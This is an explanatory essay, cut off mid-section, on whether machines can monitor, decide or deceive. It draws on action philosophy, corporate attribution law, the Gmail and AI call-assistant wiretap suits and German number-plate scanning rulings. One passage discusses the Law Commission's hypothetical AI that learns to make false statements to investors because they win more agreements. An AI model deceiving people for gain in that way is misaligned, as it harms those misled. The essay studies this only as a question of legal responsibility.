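# When automated computation counts as an act: surveillance, deception and decision by machines

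## Why it matters whether a machine has acted

Laws and moral judgements often use verbs such as "monitor", "decide" and "deceive", which ordinarily describe things a person knowingly does. Computers in banks, police stations and government offices now do much of the work that those verbs once described. Courts, regulators and philosophers disagree about whether the verbs still apply when a program runs and no person looks, chooses or lies.

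An invented case shows the difficulty. A customer writes to her bank to ask whether she can move her savings on Friday. A program turns the text into numbers and computes a score for the likelihood of fraud. The score passes a threshold, so the program sets a flag on her account that blocks withdrawals for ten days. Another part of the program, which has no access to the flag, writes and sends a reply saying that her savings are available at any time. She relies on the reply, cannot pay on Friday, and loses the flat she was buying. No employee sees the message, the flag or the reply.

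When a bank's system freezes a customer's account, it is true that the bank's computers processed data, but that description gives her nothing to complain of. Saying that the system monitored her correspondence, decided to freeze her account and deceived her about it is a much larger claim. People who monitor something are aware of it. People who decide choose one course when they could have taken another, and people who deceive normally know the truth and want someone else to miss it. Monitoring, deciding and deceiving are agent-laden acts, meaning that their ordinary descriptions imply someone who perceives, believes, intends or chooses.

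### Events and acts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, a fire is active, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that a fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes both from the things people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or protesting against an injustice. The bank's program is hard to classify because it is no more alive than the fire, yet it produces letters and frozen accounts, which used to come only from people acting intentionally.

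The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". Many other philosophers share some form of this view, according to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, lights up the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He performs one action, which is intentional when described as flipping the switch but not when described as alerting the prowler. Similarly, a bank clerk who sent the customer the same false reply by mistake would have misled someone unintentionally but answered a letter intentionally. The dispute about the program is whether what it did was intentional under any description. If it wasn't, the sending of the reply was an event, and the only people who acted were those who built the program and switched it on.

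Whether a machine has acted matters to lawyers because conduct is often wrongful only because of the state of mind behind it, and that state of mind sometimes determines which act took place. In an example from *Intention Action and States of Mind*, a chapter on criminal law, a nephew who puts sugar in his aunt's tea commits attempted murder if he believes the sugar is poison and intends to kill her, but is otherwise just making tea. Perjury requires that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it was true. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, says in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that most criminal offences and some private claims have a mental element of this sort. A practical reason for writing duties this way is that people can obey a rule against lying but could not obey a rule against ever being wrong.

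### Three tests

Under the mental-state test, an agent-laden act occurs only if some mind had the relevant awareness, belief or intention. Under the effects test, it occurs if the affected person suffers the consequence the rule is meant to prevent, whoever or whatever caused it. Under the role test, it occurs if the machine does the job a person would otherwise have done. The three tests give different results in the case of the bank's customer.

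| Did the system... | Mental-state test | Effects test | Role test |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor her? | No: nobody became aware of what she wrote | Yes: her message cost her access to her account | Yes: a fraud clerk would have done the same sifting |
| decide to freeze her account? | No, unless an earlier choice of threshold counts as a choice about her | Yes: she lost the use of her savings for ten days | Yes: an officer would otherwise have chosen whether to freeze it |
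| deceive her? | No: nobody knew the reply was false or wanted to mislead her | Yes: she believed something false and lost by it | Doubtful: a clerk who could not see the flag would have made an honest mistake |

The effects and role tests give the same result about monitoring here only because the customer was harmed. If the score had stayed below the threshold and the program had deleted everything a second later, it would still have done the clerk's sifting, but the customer would seem to have been unaffected. Someone could still argue that she was harmed, if the rule is meant to prevent the loss of privacy itself or the caution people adopt when they know that software scans their mail. Much of the argument that appears to be about machines is about how to describe the harm.

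The mental-state test also leaves unclear whose mind counts and at what time. An engineer set the fraud threshold months earlier, knowing that the program would freeze every account above it. If that general choice is enough, the bank decided to freeze this account. If somebody had to consider this particular customer, nobody decided to freeze it. The role test presupposes a job that a person would have done, but no bank would have hired enough clerks to read every message from every customer. It also fits "decide" better than "deceive", because a job description covers the work but not whether the person doing it is honest.

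Each test has a drawback. Under the mental-state test, a firm could escape a duty by automating the work and taking care not to look. The effects test, applied alone, would count a power cut that locked the customer out of her account as a decision by the bank.

### How a company knows things

The law has long treated companies, which have no minds, as able to know, intend and lie. It does this through attribution, which treats what one person or thing did or knew as done or known by another. Worthington (2015), in *Agents Behaving Badly*, quotes a 2014 judicial definition of attribution as the reasoning by which a court treats the conduct or state of mind of one or more human beings as the company's own, to settle the company's rights and liabilities.

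English courts once did this by looking for the company's "directing mind and will". Viscount Haldane coined the phrase in a case about cargo lost from a badly maintained ship. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), it remained canonical for some eighty years, until Lord Hoffmann displaced it in the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand.

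Meridian was an investment manager in Hong Kong. In 1990 its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, used funds it managed to help a group buy 49 per cent of a cash-rich New Zealand company. They had authority to trade in shares but misused it, and neither the board nor the managing director knew. The purchase briefly made Meridian a substantial shareholder, and a New Zealand statute required substantial shareholders to give notice once they knew of their status. Meridian gave no notice, and the question was whether it had known.

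The New Zealand Court of Appeal held that Meridian had known, because Koo was its directing mind and will. The Privy Council reached the same result for a different reason. A court first uses the company's constitution, company law and the ordinary rules of agency to decide whose acts are the company's. In exceptional cases, those rules would defeat the purpose of a particular statute, and the court must then work out from the statute itself whose act or knowledge should count. The purpose of this statute was disclosure, so the Privy Council attributed Koo's knowledge to Meridian because he had acquired the shares with the company's authority, whether or not he was its directing mind in any general sense.

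In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann said that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. This supports the claim that a machine can know or decide. If a company can know something without being conscious, then a lack of consciousness alone does not rule out treating a computer's operation as knowledge in law. Whether it counts depends on which rule applies and what the rule is for.

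*Meridian* helps only to a point, because it attributed to the company knowledge that Koo actually had. Some of the bank's employees know that the program freezes accounts and sends replies, but none knew of this freeze or this reply. The Law Commission discusses a similar case, in which a company lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more agreements, and makes them. Under English law, it is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to induce an investment. The company knew that the system was sending messages, but not that it was sending any particular one. It may not have been reckless either, if the risk looked remote and the testing had been reasonable. If so, nobody has committed the offence, which is an example of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Parliament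 could close the gap by statute, for example by treating the system's output as the company's own statement, but *Meridian* alone does not close it, because no employee has the relevant state of mind to attribute to the company.

### Describing a machine by its aims

Another way to fill the gap is to ask whether the program's behaviour justifies words like "wants" and "believes". The usual starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how one might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one would trace the machine's electrical states, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one would follow its program step by step, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The intentional stance does work. One assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, works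 out the most rational move, and expects that move. Dennett claimed here only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer yields predictions. He set aside the question of whether it "really" has them as misplaced.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many instances is a believer in the fullest sense. He recognised that this might seem to include a lectern. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would not move, so the description adds no predictive power. Where the stance does add predictive power, he argues, it picks out something real. Martian physicists who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall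 Street would still miss something if they did not see that a broker could have placed the same order for 500 shares with quite different finger movements.

The standard objection is that a description can be useful without being true. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that chemistry explains an animal's movements more deeply and precisely than its wants do. Saying that an animal wants something therefore needs some justification. If it needed none, we could say that thermostats have beliefs too, but if the only justification is that nobody knows the chemistry, the description is a stopgap.

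Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, brings the objection closer to blame. Dennett had conceded that we would be unsettled to discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars. But the puppets would be just as predictable as before, so if predictability were all there is to belief, the discovery should change nothing. Stich concludes that the concept of belief that matters morally is about what goes on inside the believer. He admits that this is a hunch with little argument behind it, but most people would share it, and in the puppet case they would presumably blame whoever held the controls rather than the puppet.

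He also has a more practical complaint, which is that the stance starts by assuming perfect rationality. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, a strict user of the stance must suppose either that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he wants to cheat. Everyone else assumes that he is bad at sums. Dennett did at times allow for corrections of this kind, but without them the method tends to treat errors as lies. That is a problem when a chatbot has said something false, because the dispute is over whether it made an error or lied.

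One can accept these objections and still use the more modest notion of a functional intention. This is a goal ascribed to a system because it explains and predicts what the system does, with no claim about experience. The notion separates two cases that look alike from outside. The bank's reply was false because the part of the program that wrote it had no access to the flag, so ascribing a goal of misleading customers would not help explain it. In the Law Commission's example, the system made false statements because they brought in agreements, and it would presumably have made true ones if those had brought in more.

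Several authors have tried to define intention precisely enough for legal use. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reviews earlier proposals, including one by Abbott and Sarch, who would infer a machine's intention from actions that make an outcome more likely. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal definition, under which an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model of the world. Because the definition depends on the agent's model, an agent can intend an outcome it fails to bring about, just as the nephew with the sugar intends a death. The definition excludes side effects that the agent foresees but does not aim at. It is hard to apply because someone has to find out what the system's causal model is, and the Law Commission observes that even the developers of machine-learning systems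 struggle to say why their systems produce a given output.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system's behaviour rather than examining its internal workings. Evaluators would give it 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), persistence over time and coherence, and the average would place it on one of five levels. They call this a measurement proposal and have not yet validated it. The equal weights fit poorly with legal ideas of intent. A system that scored zero on foresight and full marks on everything else would average 3.2 and land on the second-highest level, although a result that nobody could foresee is a standard example of one that nobody intended. Chiappetta and Mahari leave the duties with people, not the machine, and treat a high score as a reason to supervise the system more closely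 or give it less freedom.

### Four questions

Disputes about machine acts are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each. The first is which verb is at issue, because on the same facts the bank's customer might fail to show that the program deceived her but succeed in showing that it decided. The second is what the losing or objecting side said was missing: a human reader, an intention, a conclusion that somebody had reached, or any effect on the person complaining. The third is which test the court, regulator or philosopher used, whether or not they named it. The fourth is who bore the consequence, which does not follow from the other three answers. A judge could hold that nobody lied to the customer and still make the bank pay for the flat, or could agree that the program deceived her and still leave her with the loss because no person had done anything wrong.

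## Email scanning and AI call assistants: can a machine eavesdrop?

When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it planned to pay for the service with advertisements matched to the contents of people's email. Software scanned each message for its topic and placed a related advertisement beside it. Critics said that Google was reading private letters. Google replied that no employee read anything, because only a computer did. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes one executive who compared worrying about this to worrying about your dog seeing you naked.

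That reply applies the mental-state test to the verb "read", and ordinary usage gives it some support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* describes surveillance as "paying close and sustained attention to another person". If attention requires a mind, a program that matches the word "Lisbon" to an airline advertisement pays attention to nobody. But the program still does something with the message, and people have argued ever since about what to call it. Software can now answer phone calls too.

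### Nobody was listening

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave the best-known statement of the defence in the *Washington Post* in December 2005. Newspapers had just revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Posner argued that a machine cannot invade privacy just by collecting and processing data, because a computer is not sentient. Computers search the data for names, numbers and other signs of intelligence value, and officers see only what the computers select. On this view, the sifting protects privacy because it keeps people from reading most messages.

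Human watchers can be worse than software. *Unblinking Eyes*, a paper by the philosopher Kevin Macnish on security cameras, cites a study of British camera operators in the mid-1990s. Teenagers made up less than 15 per cent of the population but 39 per cent of the people the operators chose to watch, and 65 per cent of those they watched for no obvious reason. Macnish argues that software which alerted an operator only to likely threats would improve everyone else's privacy, although he warns that it can have prejudices built in. This supports Posner's argument only where a person would otherwise have looked. Nobody at Google would have read Gmail users' mail if the software had not, so the software did not save them from a human reader.

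The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to email in 1986, forbids people to "intercept" communications, and defines interception as acquiring their contents with a device. In *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, Boyden (2012) argued that a program that scans messages and leaves no record of their contents does not intercept them, because interception requires "at least the potential for human awareness of the contents". He accepted that a program breaks the law if it discloses the contents to somebody, and that automated scanning can hurt people, but he argued that the harms from scanning are not privacy harms and belong under other laws.

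Macnish has defended a philosophical version, in which a person loses informational privacy only when someone who can understand the information actually gets access to it. A burglar who opens a letter in a language he cannot read, for example, has the letter but does not learn the writer's secret. Software that lacks understanding is in the same position, however many letters it opens. Macnish still thinks mass surveillance is deeply problematic, but mostly for reasons unrelated to privacy.

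All this assumes that privacy is about who gets access to information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival theories in which privacy is about control over information. On these theories, a Gmail user would seem to lose some privacy as soon as Google uses her email for a purpose she did not choose, whether or not anyone understands the email. Philosophers have not settled which account is right.

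### What a dog cannot do

Schneier examined the executive's comparison of a computer to a dog. A dog cannot remember the details of what it saw or tell anyone about them, but a computer may store a copy, which a hacker could steal, the company could use or the FBI could demand. The company can promise that no copy exists, but the person being watched has no way to check.

Schneier conceded that if somebody could isolate a computer as completely as a dog, there would be no reason to worry about it. Like Boyden, he treated the possibility of human awareness as decisive, but they differed over how often it is absent. Boyden had in mind a program that keeps no record, whereas Schneier thought that outsiders could never be sure they were dealing with one. Schneier went too far, though, in saying that something is surveillance merely because people could look, since a postal worker carrying a sack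 of letters could open any of them but isn't conducting surveillance by carrying it.

Jay Stanley (2012), in *Computers vs. Humans*, a post for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued instead that eavesdropping is an invasion to the extent that it has real-world consequences for the person overheard. He imagined eavesdroppers of varying intelligence. A crude one hears a man say "globalization really sucks" and labels him an activist. A better one notices that he was being sarcastic and that he sits on the board of an international bank. Intelligence makes the eavesdropper more accurate, but Stanley did not think it was what made eavesdropping an invasion.

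This is the effects test. It covers a machine that puts people on a watch list, and it explains why the crude eavesdropper might be the more frightening of the two. It does not easily account for a neighbour who watches someone through a bedroom window for years and tells no one. Most people would say he had invaded that person's privacy, though he changed nothing in their life.

Stanley was responding to a letter in which the NSA told two senators that it could not say how many Americans it had eavesdropped on, partly because finding out would itself violate Americans' privacy. He guessed that the agency held many records that computers had scanned but no person had reviewed. If only a human reader can violate someone's privacy, an agency that has people read such records to count its violations will commit more of them.

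A 1982 Defense Department manual had already adopted a similar idea, counting information as "collected" only once an intelligence employee had received it for official use, and electronic data only once it was in "intelligible form". Schneier complained that the NSA could therefore copy everyone's email, store it and search it for keywords by computer without collecting any of it. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, compared the agency's holdings to a library in which very few of the books are ever read. Schneier replied by imagining a friend with thousands of books at home who claims to have collected only the ones he has read. The department replaced the definition in 2016. Information now counts as collected when an intelligence component receives it, whether or not the component keeps it, unless the information only passes through a computer momentarily.

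The campaign group Privacy International took up the same point after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. Its *Computers vs Humans* argues that the intrusion happens before any officer looks, because computers have already graded people's messages for suspicion and listed their private accounts. It cites a leaked training document, which says that about 5 per cent of the communications at that stage were of definite interest, 20 per cent were definitely irrelevant, and the value of the rest was uncertain. These figures are a problem for Posner, who relied on the computers to keep irrelevant messages away from officers. However, they show that the filter was poor, not that filtering is itself an intrusion.

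### Machines that act and machines that understand

Posner was writing about computers that sorted messages and passed a few of them to an officer, who looked at them before anyone acted on them. Nothing happened to the people whose messages the computers did not select. In the earlier example, a computer froze the bank customer's account because of what she wrote, without an officer looking at it. A computer can do that without being sentient, so its lack of sentience does not show that her complaint is unfounded.

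Boyden's answer is that her complaint is about the freeze, not about privacy. This is partly right. If the bank had frozen the account because of her balance, which it has every right to look at, she would object only to the freeze. But if it freezes the account because of a sentence in a private letter, she can also object to how it found out, and that objection is hard to explain without mentioning privacy.

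A machine that interprets language raises a different problem. Heather MacDonald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended a plan to screen airline passengers by saying that the computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". Stanley quotes the remark as typical of its time, and it was probably true of software then. The call assistants in later court cases transcribe a conversation, identify what the caller wants and suggest replies for the employee.

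AI call assistants pose the biggest problem for Macnish's argument. In Dennett's sense, such a system understands a call, because assuming that it does is a good way to predict what it will do. If that kind of understanding is enough, an automated system can take away someone's privacy with no person involved. Macnish could save the argument by replying that real understanding requires consciousness, but it is unclear why that should matter to the caller. The burglar was harmless because he could do nothing with what the letter said. If a system can answer questions about the caller's diagnosis and pass it on, whether it also has experiences seems irrelevant.

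Posner's argument is unaffected, because fluency doesn't make a machine sentient. Boyden's still holds in principle but no longer covers much, because a transcript is a record that a person can read. Schneier's and Stanley's arguments never depended on the machine being unintelligent.

### The Gmail suits

American courts considered narrower questions about Gmail. Gmail users and people who had written to them sued Google under the Wiretap Act and several state laws, including the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. The cases were consolidated before Judge Lucy Koh in the Northern District of California as *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*. Google asked her to dismiss them, arguing that the Wiretap Act exempts what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business and that users had consented.

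In September 2013 Koh rejected both arguments and let most of the claims proceed. She read the exemption narrowly, as requiring some link between the interception and the provider's ability to offer the service. She reasoned that Google did not need to scan emails for advertising in order to deliver them, and that its terms had not told users clearly enough about the scanning. Google's main public defence had been that no human read the emails, but this did not get the case dismissed. The case never reached trial. In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because the court would have had to work out person by person who had consented.

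Daniel Matera had no Gmail account, so Google could not say that he had accepted its terms. He sued in 2015 over messages he had sent to Gmail users, and Koh again refused to dismiss the claims in 2016. She rejected the parties' first settlement in March 2017 and approved a revised one the following year. In it, Google agreed not to scan messages for advertising before they reached the recipient's inbox. The timing mattered because the laws in question protect messages in transit. Google had by then announced that it would stop using Gmail to personalise advertisements altogether. The class members received no money, and no court finally decided whether the scanning was eavesdropping.

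### The tape recorder defence

*Ambriz v. Google* raised the question again. The case concerns Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which Google sells to other companies for their call centres. Its virtual agent can talk to callers. If the call moves to a human employee, the software gives the employee a transcript of the conversation, keeps transcribing in real time, and suggests articles, next steps and "smart replies". Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, sued in October 2023. Other plaintiffs later joined him, and the complaint also named Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot as users of the service. The plaintiffs said nobody had told them Google was transcribing and analysing their calls.

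A judge dismissed the original complaint in June 2024, as Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024) reported. The plaintiffs rewrote it, and on February 10, 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California allowed the new version to proceed.

They relied on section 631(a) of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. In a later case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) divides the section into four clauses. One forbids intentionally tapping a telephone line. Another forbids wilfully reading a message in transit, or trying to learn its contents, without the consent of everyone involved. A third forbids using information obtained in either way, and the fourth forbids helping someone else do any of this.

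The law against eavesdropping does not apply to the parties to a conversation. The usual authority is *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), in which a man taped his own telephone call and later played the tape to other people. The California Court of Appeal held that he had not broken the law, because only a third party can listen to a conversation secretly. Nobody would accuse the maker of the tape recorder of eavesdropping either. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* reports that Google called its service "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder". On this analogy, Verizon was a party to the call and was using a device that Google had only supplied.

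The plaintiffs' argument starts from *Ribas v. Clark* (1985). A woman asked a friend to listen in on a telephone call with her former husband without telling her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that this could break the law. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting in an unannounced second listener, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". Those words suggest that a machine can eavesdrop, but the listener in *Ribas* was a person, so the court did not need to address devices.

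Judges have used two tests to decide whether a software company is more like a tape recorder used by its client or a friend listening in. Under the extension test, the judge looks at what the company did with the data. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), FullStory had recorded people's keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling on Noom's website so that Noom, its client, could play them back. FullStory stored the recordings but, as far as the complaint showed, had not used them itself, so the judge treated it as an extension of Noom. Under the capability test, which comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), the judge looks at whether the company could use the data for its own benefit. The two tests give different results only when a company could use the data for its own benefit but has not done so.

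| What the software company does with the conversations | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them for its client and has no way to use them itself | Tool of the client | Tool of the client |
| Could use them for its own products, with no evidence that it has | Tool of the client | Third party |
| Uses them for its own products | Third party | Third party |

Google said that it belonged in the middle row because it had not used the calls to train its models and could do so only with the client's permission. This argument did not help Google because Lin chose the capability test. National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) explains that she held that a contract forbidding Google to use the data did not take away its ability to use it. She inferred that ability from Google's own terms, which said that it might use the data if a client agreed.

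### Why capability was enough

The argument for the capability test rests mainly on the structure of the statute. Section 631(a) has a separate clause against using what one has overheard. That clause would be redundant if a company also had to use the information to violate the clause against reading. The judge in *Javier* added that the court in *Ribas* had treated the unannounced listening itself as the wrong, without asking what the friend intended or what she did with what she heard.

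The stage of the case also mattered. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they support a plausible claim. Someone who calls Verizon cannot see what happens on Google's servers, so if she had to say at the outset how Google used her call, she would need facts that only Google had.

Some complaints fail the capability test. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, people who had used an online chat with Kaiser, a healthcare company, sued Salesforce, which supplied the chat software. Their original complaint failed in 2023 because it gave no reason to think that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to Kaiser. They amended it to allege that Salesforce used the chats to train its AI models, and that version survived in 2024. Still, most companies that hold other people's data could find some use for it. The test therefore has the same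 weakness as Schneier's claim that the ability to look is enough, because it treats a company that keeps its promises the same as one that has made none.

ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) sets out Google's other defences. One was that the complaint described acts by the software, which is not a "person" under the statute. Lin briefly rejected this, reasoning that Google is a corporation, a corporation is legally a person, and Google had acted through its technology. This is attribution, but it goes further than *Meridian*, where the company was treated as knowing what one of its employees actually knew. Lin did not require any Google employee to know about these calls. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to a tape recorder. If the software is a tool, somebody was using it, and the only dispute is whether that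 was Verizon, Google or both.

Google also said the plaintiffs had not shown that it read anything in transit. Lin thought it was enough that the complaint alleged that Google "monitors the state of the conversation", identifies the caller's intent and transcribes the call, all in real time. This reasoning comes close to the role test. A person who listened to the call, wrote down every word and passed notes to the employee would plainly be trying to learn what the caller was saying, and Lin did not think it mattered that a program was doing it instead.

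### Ordering a pizza

The statute does refer to a state of mind, because it requires the reading to be wilful. Judge Susan Illston dealt with that requirement in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* in August 2025. Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, where an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's and she gave it her order, name, address and card number. The voice was software run by ConverseNow, which handles phone orders for more than a thousand restaurants. ConverseNow told the court that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston called the remark flippant and pointed out that Taylor was worried about her card details.

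ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the call, since its software had answered. Illston rejected this because Taylor had called Domino's and thought she was speaking to Domino's. Similarly, someone who answered another person's phone and pretended to be them could hardly defend themselves by claiming to be a party to the call.

Illston separated two questions that Taylor's lawyers had treated as one. To show that ConverseNow was a third party, Taylor needed to show only that it could use her call for its own purposes. She also had to show that it meant to intercept the call. Illston found the complaint's allegations of intent sufficient, because ConverseNow had contracts with restaurants to intercept calls and had tailored its software to Domino's telephone system.

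ConverseNow's general decision to process every call was enough to meet the mental-state test, even if nobody there had thought about Taylor. That is one answer to the question of whose state of mind counts and when. It also means the test gives companies little protection in these cases, because a company that builds a machine to listen to calls will find it hard to argue that the listening was unintentional.

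### What a plaintiff still has to show

A plaintiff who wins on capability has established that the company is a third party, but not that it read anything. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a ruling for the shoe company in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a case about a chat feature on its website. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the evidence showed at most that the software supplier could read the messages, not that it had accessed them in transit. The case was at summary judgment, when a plaintiff has had a chance to gather evidence and has to produce some. An article on Mondaq describes a similar result in October 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria found it undisputed that tracking software on a clinic's website had not read the patient's messages in transit.

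To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury and not just a violation of a statute. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, decided in August 2025, a plaintiff complained that Microsoft's Clarity software had recorded how she moved around a shopping website. The Ninth Circuit held that she lacked standing because she could point to "no embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private information" that the software had collected. It compared Clarity to a shop assistant watching customers.

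*Popa* and *Ambriz* conflict less sharply than Aiello argues. Aiello considers them incompatible because a plaintiff can win under *Ambriz* by showing what the technology could do, while under *Popa* she must show actual harm. But Lin was deciding what the California statute covers, and the judges in *Popa* were deciding who may sue in federal court. A telephone call in which someone gives her card number is also more private than a record of her scrolling.

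A case in Illinois supports this reading. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a woman sued over RingCentral's telephone software, which transcribed and summarised calls to dental clinics and analysed the callers' mood. The judge ruled in January 2026 that she had standing to sue. According to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026), the judge compared RingCentral's secret listening to intrusion upon seclusion, a long-established wrong in American law. Boyden, however, holds that listening by a machine alone is not a privacy harm.

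Lisota still lost, because she had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act and the judge applied its ordinary-course exemption, which Google had invoked unsuccessfully in 2013. RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", so transcribing and analysing calls was part of the service. The judge thought that this met even the narrow version of the exemption, and distinguished cases in which companies had used what they intercepted for advertising. This reasoning follows from the Act's text, with the strange result that a company may be breaking the law if it listens to calls as a sideline, yet may not be if listening is its main product. California's statute has been more useful to plaintiffs, and in November 2025 another federal judge in the state adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*.

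In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs said that Google had switched on Gemini, its AI assistant, in Gmail, Chat and Meet without asking, and that Gemini "could have" picked up financial, medical and other sensitive information. A federal court in California dismissed the case on July 7, 2026. The lawyer Vivian Wen reports that the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury because they had not identified any personal data that Gemini "actually accessed or used". They also could not get an order against future harm, because they could turn the feature off.

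Aiello predicted this gap. Capability can make a company an eavesdropper under California law without giving the person it may have overheard the right to sue in federal court. The ruling in *Thele* may turn out to have depended on how the complaint was written. The judge gave the plaintiffs permission to amend it, and they had done so by October.

### Claims without rulings

*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes two more suits, both from late July 2026. The details below are the plaintiffs' allegations.

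In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a Californian says that she called a Chipotle restaurant and that SoundHound's voice agent answered, transcribed the call, took her name and card details and kept them to improve its models. She heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that the notice did not disclose that another company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. In support, she cites SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversations to improve its services.

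Thompson sued in state court and made claims only under state law. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, think she probably did so to avoid the federal rules on standing. Her claim under section 632.7 of the California act, which covers recording calls on mobile and cordless telephones, already looks weaker than the rest. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a federal magistrate judge held in *Guerra v. Papa John's* that this section does not apply when one side of the call uses an internet telephone system. State courts do not have to follow that ruling.

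*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns a program that takes notes in online meetings. Other such programs often join a meeting as a visible participant, but Granola takes the sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers. Its website advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The plaintiff, who never used Granola, says she was in a meeting with someone who did, and that she could not consent to its listening because she did not know about it. She acknowledges in the complaint that Granola can post a notice in the meeting chat, but says it does so only if the user turns this on.

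Granola's user was a party to the meeting, and the Wiretap Act generally allows an interception if one party agrees to it. The plaintiff therefore relies on an exception for interceptions made to commit another crime or wrong, and says that Granola's breaches of California law qualify. Her case also divides responsibility in a new way, because a colleague or acquaintance in the meeting started the recording, but she is suing the company that built the program and, she says, used the meeting to improve its models.

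Bleicher and Landis reported no ruling in either case as of October 22, 2026. No one has decided whether Google eavesdropped on callers through its call-centre service. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was again trying to have claims about the service dismissed. The dispute had moved on to consent, and the plaintiffs argued that Google could not rely for it on the privacy policies of the companies people had called.

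## Police scanning of number plates, faces and files: does a search with no match affect anyone?

The software in the telephone cases usually left a transcript, but police forces also run searches designed to keep no record of non-matches. A camera reads the number plate of every passing car, a computer compares each plate with a list of wanted vehicles, and the software deletes the plates that aren't on the list before anyone sees them. A driver whose plate isn't listed never finds out and loses nothing, and German judges disagreed for a decade about whether the police had done anything to him.

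The dispute was over whether a search with no match counts as an "interference". The German constitution protects a right to informational self-determination, roughly a right to control what others do with data about oneself. The state may interfere with that right only for a good enough reason and under a statute that sets out when and why. If a search does not interfere with the right, the state does not have to justify it, and a court has no reason to ask whether the statute is adequate.

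### Eight million scans a month

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Automatisierte Kennzeichenerfassung* (2014), a judgment of Germany's highest administrative court, describes how Bavaria's plate readers work. Bavaria began using them in 2006 and by 2014 had 25, most of them fixed beside motorways. A camera photographs each car from behind with an invisible infrared flash. Software reads the plate number and sends it to a computer in a locked roadside box, which compares it with German and European lists of wanted plates. If the computer finds no match, it overwrites the picture with grey and deletes the plate number from its working memory.

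If the plate-reading software finds a match, it alerts the police, and an officer compares the photograph with the entry on the list. The software has often misread the plate, in which case the officer presses a button marked "remove". Otherwise the officer saves the record and may have the car stopped.

Bavaria first compiled detailed figures for June to September 2011. In each of those months its number-plate readers made about 8 million scans and produced 40,000 to 50,000 alerts, of which 500 to 600 were genuine. About one scan in 15,000 matched a plate the police wanted, and roughly 99 alerts in 100 were mistakes. The figures count scans, so one commuter could account for dozens. The man who challenged the Bavarian system drove about 25,000 kilometres a year, much of it between a home in Bavaria and another in Austria.

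### The 2008 ruling

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, first considered plate readers in March 2008, in *Automatisierte Erfassung von Kraftfahrzeugkennzeichen*. Drivers in the states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein had brought the complaints. Hesse told the judges that checking a plate against the search list took about a second on average. Its readers held at most nine plates in memory, and new plates overwrote the old ones. The list contained 2,719,368 plates in October 2007.

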